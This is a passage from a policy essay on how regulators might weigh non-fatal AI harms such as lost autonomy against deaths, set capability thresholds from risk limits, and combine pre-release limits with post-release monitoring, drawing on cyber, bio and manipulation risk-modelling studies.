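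A regulator can measure the loss without settling this dispute. The survey on years without elections would cover the collective loss, because respondents consider a whole country and the regulator doesn't have to multiply an individual weight by the population. The regulator should not add a separate amount for each citizen's lost rights, because respondents would probably have included those in their answers.

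### Losses that never end

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one way this could happen. Civilization could also collapse and never recover, or people could survive in a permanently terrible society. Rulers might impose such a society by force, or people might be stuck in one that nobody wants. Ord also considers a society that most people want but that falls far short of what they could have had.

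How long such a loss lasts can matter more than its weight. The next table shows how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of rights in the country of 50 million, assuming a constant population and 40 years of life lost per death. A 3% discount also reduces the loss counted for each death, from 40 years to about 23.

| Duration of the loss | Equivalent deaths, no discount | Equivalent deaths, 3% discount |
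|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| 10 years | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| 100 years | 11 million | 5.8 million |
| 1,000 years | 110 million | 6.2 million |

Without a discount, the loss of rights becomes worse than a pandemic that kills 20 million people at once if it lasts more than about 186 years, but with the discount it never does, even if it lasts forever. A regulator could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the discount, which has nothing to do with how bad either event is for the people who live through it.

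Ord rejects discounting people's wellbeing just because they live later, but he accepts discounting for the chance that a future never arrives. For a lost democracy, this means estimating how long the regime that replaced it would last. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would last about 100 years on average. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes estimates of the value of preventing catastrophes for ignoring background risk, the other dangers that could cut the future short anyway. Correcting this and two other mistakes greatly lowers the estimates.

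Anyone who refuses to add up small losses across many people also has trouble justifying work to protect the far future. A safeguard that reduces the chance of a permanent catastrophe by one in a million improves each future person's prospects only slightly, so the case for it depends on adding up a vast number of these improvements. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* that plausible doubts about such aggregation conflict with prioritizing this work. Someone who ignores small losses to many users today can't consistently justify the safeguard by its small benefits to many future people.

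One reason to avoid irreversible losses depends less on these sums. The weights for autonomy and political freedom are uncertain, and later research may show that they are much too low. A country that still holds elections could then change its laws, but one that had permanently lost control of its government could not, even if most of its people wanted to.

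## Could a common scale set capability thresholds?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has test results but doesn't yet know what harm the model will do, so it needs to know which score is too high. In principle, someone could use a common scale to set a limit on expected harm, measured in years of life, and work backwards from that limit to a score. The arithmetic is easy, but getting the numbers for it is hard. Recent studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons show which of these numbers researchers can estimate.

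### A worked threshold

The figures in this example are illustrative. The calculation starts with a reference harm that nearly everyone accepts as severe, such as 1,000 deaths. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, the loss is 40,000 life-years. If a regulator will tolerate a model that adds a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of such an event, the limit on expected harm is 40 life-years per year (40,000 × 0.001).

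The next step is to choose a non-fatal scenario. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to run a network of fake online companions, and for a year 100,000 people let their companions decide whom they see, what they believe and where their money goes. The severity of this outcome is:

life-years lost = people × weight × duration in years

At a weight of 0.1, the loss is 10,000 life-years, a quarter of the reference harm of 1,000 deaths. At 0.4, it is 40,000 life-years, which equals the reference harm. Nobody has measured a weight for a loss like this. The ASCOT weight of 0.203 for losing all control over daily life falls between 0.1 and 0.4, but it comes from questions about social care.

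The modeller then multiplies the severity by the yearly probability that the AI model adds. The limit allows the model to add 0.1 percentage points at a weight of 0.4, and 0.4 points at a weight of 0.1.

The last step connects this probability to a test. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts to suppose that a particular task is the hardest one a model can solve, and to estimate how likely each step towards harm would be with that model's help. The experts repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the modeller fills in the values between them. The next table gives a hypothetical example for a test of manipulation.

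| Test score | Added yearly probability | Expected life-years lost at weight 0.1 | Expected life-years lost at weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% | 1 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.05% | 5 | 20 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 10 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 40 | 160 |

The capability threshold is therefore a score of 60% if the weight is 0.4, and 80% if it is 0.1. A model that scores above the threshold can still meet the risk limit if its safeguards are strong enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a risk limit and a test score together determine the minimum safeguards a developer needs. At a score of 80% and a weight of 0.4, the safeguards would have to remove three-quarters of the added risk.

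A company whose new model scored 70% could release it without extra safeguards under the lower weight but not under the higher one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A weight is especially easy to lower because no later event can prove it wrong. If a company forecasts two successful attacks a year and there are fifty, everyone can see the mistake, but no count of attacks could show that a weight of 0.1 should have been 0.4. The obvious protection is for someone else to choose the weight and publish it before the company tests the model.

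### Which inputs change the verdict?

If the weight is 0.2 and the model scores 60%, the expected loss is 20 life-years, half the limit. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The ranges seem plausible, but nobody has studied this scenario.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected loss as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 25% to 100% |
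| Duration | 1 year | 3 months to 4 years | 12.5% to 200% |
| People affected | 100,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | 5% to 500% |
| Added yearly probability | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 5% to 500% |
| Years of life lost per death | 40 | 50 to 10 | 40% to 200% |
| Tolerated yearly chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 5% to 500% |

The last two inputs change the limit instead of the harm. If the reference victims are old and lose only ten years each, the limit falls to 10 life-years and the same model fails.

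The weight is the most controversial number in the calculation, but in this example it has the narrowest range. If errors in the first four inputs are independent, and each range is about equally likely to contain the true value, the estimate could be about 37 times too high or too low. Knowing the weight exactly would only reduce that factor to about 34. The weight would matter more if its range were much wider, but a modeller with a limited budget would probably still learn more by studying how often such schemes succeed and how many people they reach.

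With errors this large, the true loss could be anywhere from about 1% of the limit to 18 times the limit, so the central estimate is weak evidence of whether the loss exceeds it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends leaving a margin of safety, and suggests that developers could compare the upper end of an estimate with the threshold. In this example, that would mean restricting any model whose central estimate was above about one life-year, which might include nearly every capable model. British nuclear regulation, as Koessler and her co-authors describe it, offers a compromise. A plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A similar gap between two AI thresholds would leave a middle range in which a regulator had to look at the evidence case by case.

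### What modellers can do for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the best test of whether this method works, because they leave records and most of the harm is financial. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack and found that AI increased the expected harm in seven. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to help. Each expert had to provide about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses.

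The results are still rough. For the ransomware scenario, human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times those from language models simulating experts. One human expert gave a figure one third of the baseline without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that other experts can say where they disagree.

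Anterola and colleagues estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add to worldwide cybercrime damage, which they put at about $500 billion a year. Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts. They estimated that such a model would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it online, and about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers could. They compared these figures with a limit of $1 billion taken from SB 53, although the law applies that limit to a single incident rather than a yearly total.

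How a company releases a model can therefore matter far more than a modest difference in test scores. But the model's harm total does not identify a capability threshold. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion in harm a year, far over the limit, because most of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that completes the whole attack at least once under fixed test conditions. However, they justify this by the jump in ability, and say the proposal would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

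They also estimated the probability of completing an attack in two ways. The simulation gave 60%, while multiplying estimates for the separate phases gave 8.4%. Estimates at this step differ sevenfold even in the best-studied domain, so estimates for manipulation will probably differ by more.

### What modellers can do for biological weapons

Deaths are an obvious unit of harm for biological weapons. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a score meant to be analogous to expected casualties per incident. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, converts the results of capability tests into estimates of risk. As an example of this kind of reasoning, Murray and colleagues ask how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science students able to make a virus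 as complex as influenza.

Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check the answer. Anterola and colleagues found no externally validated test that covers the whole process and still leaves room for leading models to improve. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts, but trials of the whole process have found low and inconsistent gains. An attacker also has to obtain materials and work safely in a laboratory, so a model can get much better at answering questions without making a successful attack much more likely.

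Biological risk has an accepted unit of harm but still lacks a numerical threshold. Agreeing on weights for autonomy would give manipulation an accepted unit of harm too, but not a numerical threshold.

### What a model of manipulation lacks

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but have tested it extensively only on cyber offence. They choose only tests on which the best models score well below the maximum, and a modeller applying the method to the fake companions would first need such a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports how often models succeeded in reversing an attitude, but the rates for six leading models ranged from 82% to 99%, which leaves little room to show that one model is more dangerous than another.

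The test also counts a large shift in opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation, so a model that gave people good reasons might be rated dangerous. A better test would measure whether people keep a planted belief after being corrected.

The modeller would also need a baseline for manipulation. Companies report breaches and insurers record what they cost, but a person who has handed their decisions to a fake companion may not think anything has happened, and no insurance claim records their lost judgment. Laboratory results can't easily fill the gap, since Akbulut and colleagues leave open how far studies in harmless settings apply to real manipulation.

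Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a harmful scenario in words and setting a numerical limit on its probability. For example, a regulator could say that no model may add more than a 0.1% yearly chance of someone gaining covert control over the major decisions of 100,000 people. Experts would still have to estimate the probability, but nobody would have to equate that loss of control with a number of deaths until the regulator wanted to set consistent limits for different harms.

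This works less well for losses that don't come from a single event. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method applies to diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* explains that feedback in such risks can turn small disruptions into disproportionately large ones. If each company that replaces its translators makes it harder for competitors to keep theirs, the probability of another replacement changes each time. Multiplying a fixed number of attempts by a fixed chance of success would miss this.

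### A minimum severity rule

Small losses from ordinary use can also dominate the sum. Suppose an assistant takes 0.001 of a healthy year from each of 100 million users. The total is 100,000 life-years, two and a half times the reference harm, and its probability is close to 1 because it comes from normal use. Under a limit of 40 expected life-years, the assistant could take no more than about 13 seconds a year from each user. No company could prove that its product did so little harm, and the calculation leaves out the product's benefits.

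One response is to count a person's loss only if it exceeds a floor, a simple form of limited aggregation. The next table uses a floor of 5% of a healthy year.

| Loss over one year | Life-years without a floor | Life-years with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people lose 0.1 each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 people lose 0.4 each | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 million people lose 0.001 each | 100,000 | 0 |
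| 200,000 people lose 0.5 each, and 99.8 million lose nothing | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million people lose 0.049 each | 4.9 million | 0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same average loss. A company that reported only the average would hide the harm to 200,000 people, so the rule requires data on how losses are distributed. Severe cases were rare in Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, which suggests that some of the harm from assistants could be concentrated in this way.

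The last row raises a more serious objection, because each person loses about 18 days' worth of healthy life and the rule counts none of that loss. A regulator could make the cutoff less abrupt by partly counting losses between 1% and 5%, or could set a lower floor for irreversible losses. Any floor would still be a moral judgment about which losses matter, and a company would have the same interest in raising the floor as in lowering a weight.

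### Four designs for one scenario

The next table compares four ways to turn weights or levels into a rule, including the sum with and without a floor. In this example, the fake companions also cause 600 deaths, severe loss of autonomy has a weight of 0.2, and the model has 100 million users. The table also shows how each rule would treat the loss of 0.001 of a year per user.

| Design | Illustrative rule for action | Fake companions and 600 deaths | Small loss to 100 million users |
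|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 40,000 life-years | 44,000, so act | 100,000, so act |
| Weighted sum with a floor | 40,000 life-years, ignoring losses below 0.05 | 44,000, so act | 0, so no action |
| Separate limits | 1,000 deaths, or 200,000 people with a severe loss of autonomy for a year | Neither limit reached | Neither limit reached |
| Matched levels | Level 4 of 5 for any kind of harm | Level 3 for both harms, so no action | Lowest level, so no action |
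| Monitoring | More than 30,000 users severely dependent in a month | About 120,000, so act | Probably not detected |

**The weighted sum** is the only design that adds deaths and lost autonomy together before any harm occurs. The deaths contribute 24,000 life-years, so the total reaches 40,000 only if the weight on lost autonomy is at least 0.16. The sum would also let a company offset a large loss of autonomy by making its model less likely to kill people, a trade-off many people would reject.

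**Separate limits** prevent that trade. They also allow a regulator to act on lost autonomy without comparing it with death. However, an outcome can come close to several limits without reaching any. Here the deaths are at 60% of their limit and the loss of autonomy is at 50%. A regulator could add the percentages and act at 100%, but that would be a weighted sum again, with weights implied by the choice of limits.

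European financial regulation shows that separate measures can be practical. Gomez and colleagues describe EU rules on computer failures at banks and other financial firms, which set figures for the share of users affected, the length of the disruption, the number of countries involved and the cost. A similar list for AI could include the number of people affected and how long they took to recover.

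Matched levels have the same gap between categories and hide differences within a level, but they are still useful when nobody can count the harm precisely.

**Monitoring** compares the current rate of harm among users with a baseline, as banks do with fraud. Gomez and colleagues propose three steps for AI. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm. Companies would then measure those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. The last step would be to set tolerances, such as a sudden rise above the baseline or a smaller rise that lasted several months.

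In the example, 20,000 users are severely dependent in a normal month, and the fake companions add 100,000. Monitoring would easily detect this increase, but only after many of those people had been harmed, so it can't replace a pre-release threshold for irreversible losses. It also depends on companies to collect and share the data, and Gomez and colleagues note that developers see most of the warning signs but have the least incentive to report them.

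A regulator would probably not detect the small loss. If people's scores on a 0 to 1 wellbeing scale have a standard deviation of 0.2, the regulator would need about 630,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.001. Even if it detected the change, something other than AI might have caused it.

A slow loss can also avoid triggering action if the baseline moves. Suppose the number of severely dependent users starts at 20,000 and grows by 10% a year, and the tolerance is always 50% above the previous year's number. After ten years there would be about 52,000 dependent users, and the growth would not have triggered action. With a baseline fixed at 20,000, it would exceed the tolerance in the fifth year. Anterola and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline for much the same reason in their threshold for automated AI research. That threshold would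 apply when AI progress ran at least five times faster than the earlier trend for three months. If the trend kept updating, it would come to include the acceleration.

Combining separate limits before release with monitoring afterwards seems the most workable design today, because neither depends on a weight that nobody has measured. A weighted sum is still worth calculating as a check on the limits. If it showed that one limit allowed fifty times as much harm as another, a regulator would have good reason to change one of them or explain the difference.

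### Who should choose the weights?

Developers know their models best, which helps them estimate probabilities but does little to help them judge how bad it is to lose one's independence. They also bear the burden when such a harm is given a high weight. Campos and colleagues observe that developers already decide implicitly how much risk to accept whenever they choose their safeguards. They want developers to state their limits openly and consult the public until regulators take over.

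Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set limits through a democratic process, as aviation regulators set the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures. A regulator can answer to a legislature and apply the same rule to every company, but it can also come under pressure from a government that wants its own AI industry to win. It should therefore have to publish its reasons when it departs from what the public said.

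A large survey can show what the public thinks, including people who would never attend a meeting about AI. But respondents may spend only a minute on a question they have never considered. Citizens' panels give a smaller group several days to hear evidence and argue. NICE, the English health body, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people in 2002 to advise it on questions of value. Panels this small can't measure public opinion precisely. If 60% of a random group of 50 people favour a high weight, the true public share could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%.

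Surveys could supply the weights, a panel could examine the hardest disagreements, and the regulator could choose the limit and take responsibility for it. Technical experts would estimate the probabilities separately, without being told which weight would put a model over the limit.

### A study to supply the missing weights

The survey would describe perhaps a dozen losses in plain language, including mild and severe losses of autonomy, dignity and purpose. Each description would cover what the person could no longer do and what happened to them as a result, and would present the loss as a change they did not choose. The survey should also include a few illnesses with established weights, such as moderate depression, so researchers could check the new results against the established ones.

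Respondents would first say which of two people had suffered the greater loss to their life as a whole, not just to their health. They would then choose between lives of different lengths, the method Flynn and colleagues prefer for linking such losses to death. The question about ten years without free elections would cover losses to a whole society. Respondents should be able to answer that no number of smaller losses could outweigh a death, and researchers should report those answers instead of discarding them.

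Researchers should run the study in several countries and sample four groups in each: non-users, moderate users, heavy users and people who have stopped. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, researchers would need about 860 people in each group to estimate its average weight to within 0.02. That comes to around 3,500 people per country, fewer than in several existing surveys of disability weights.

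A panel could then use Murray and colleagues' version of the Delphi method. For each question, experts give their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A weight has no true value in the same sense, so panel members would instead give the range of weights they could accept as reasonable.

Murray and colleagues also tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. Researchers could test the panel similarly by showing members a false survey average and telling them the truth afterwards. If most members accepted the false average, a regulator should not rely on the panel's weights, even if they looked precise.
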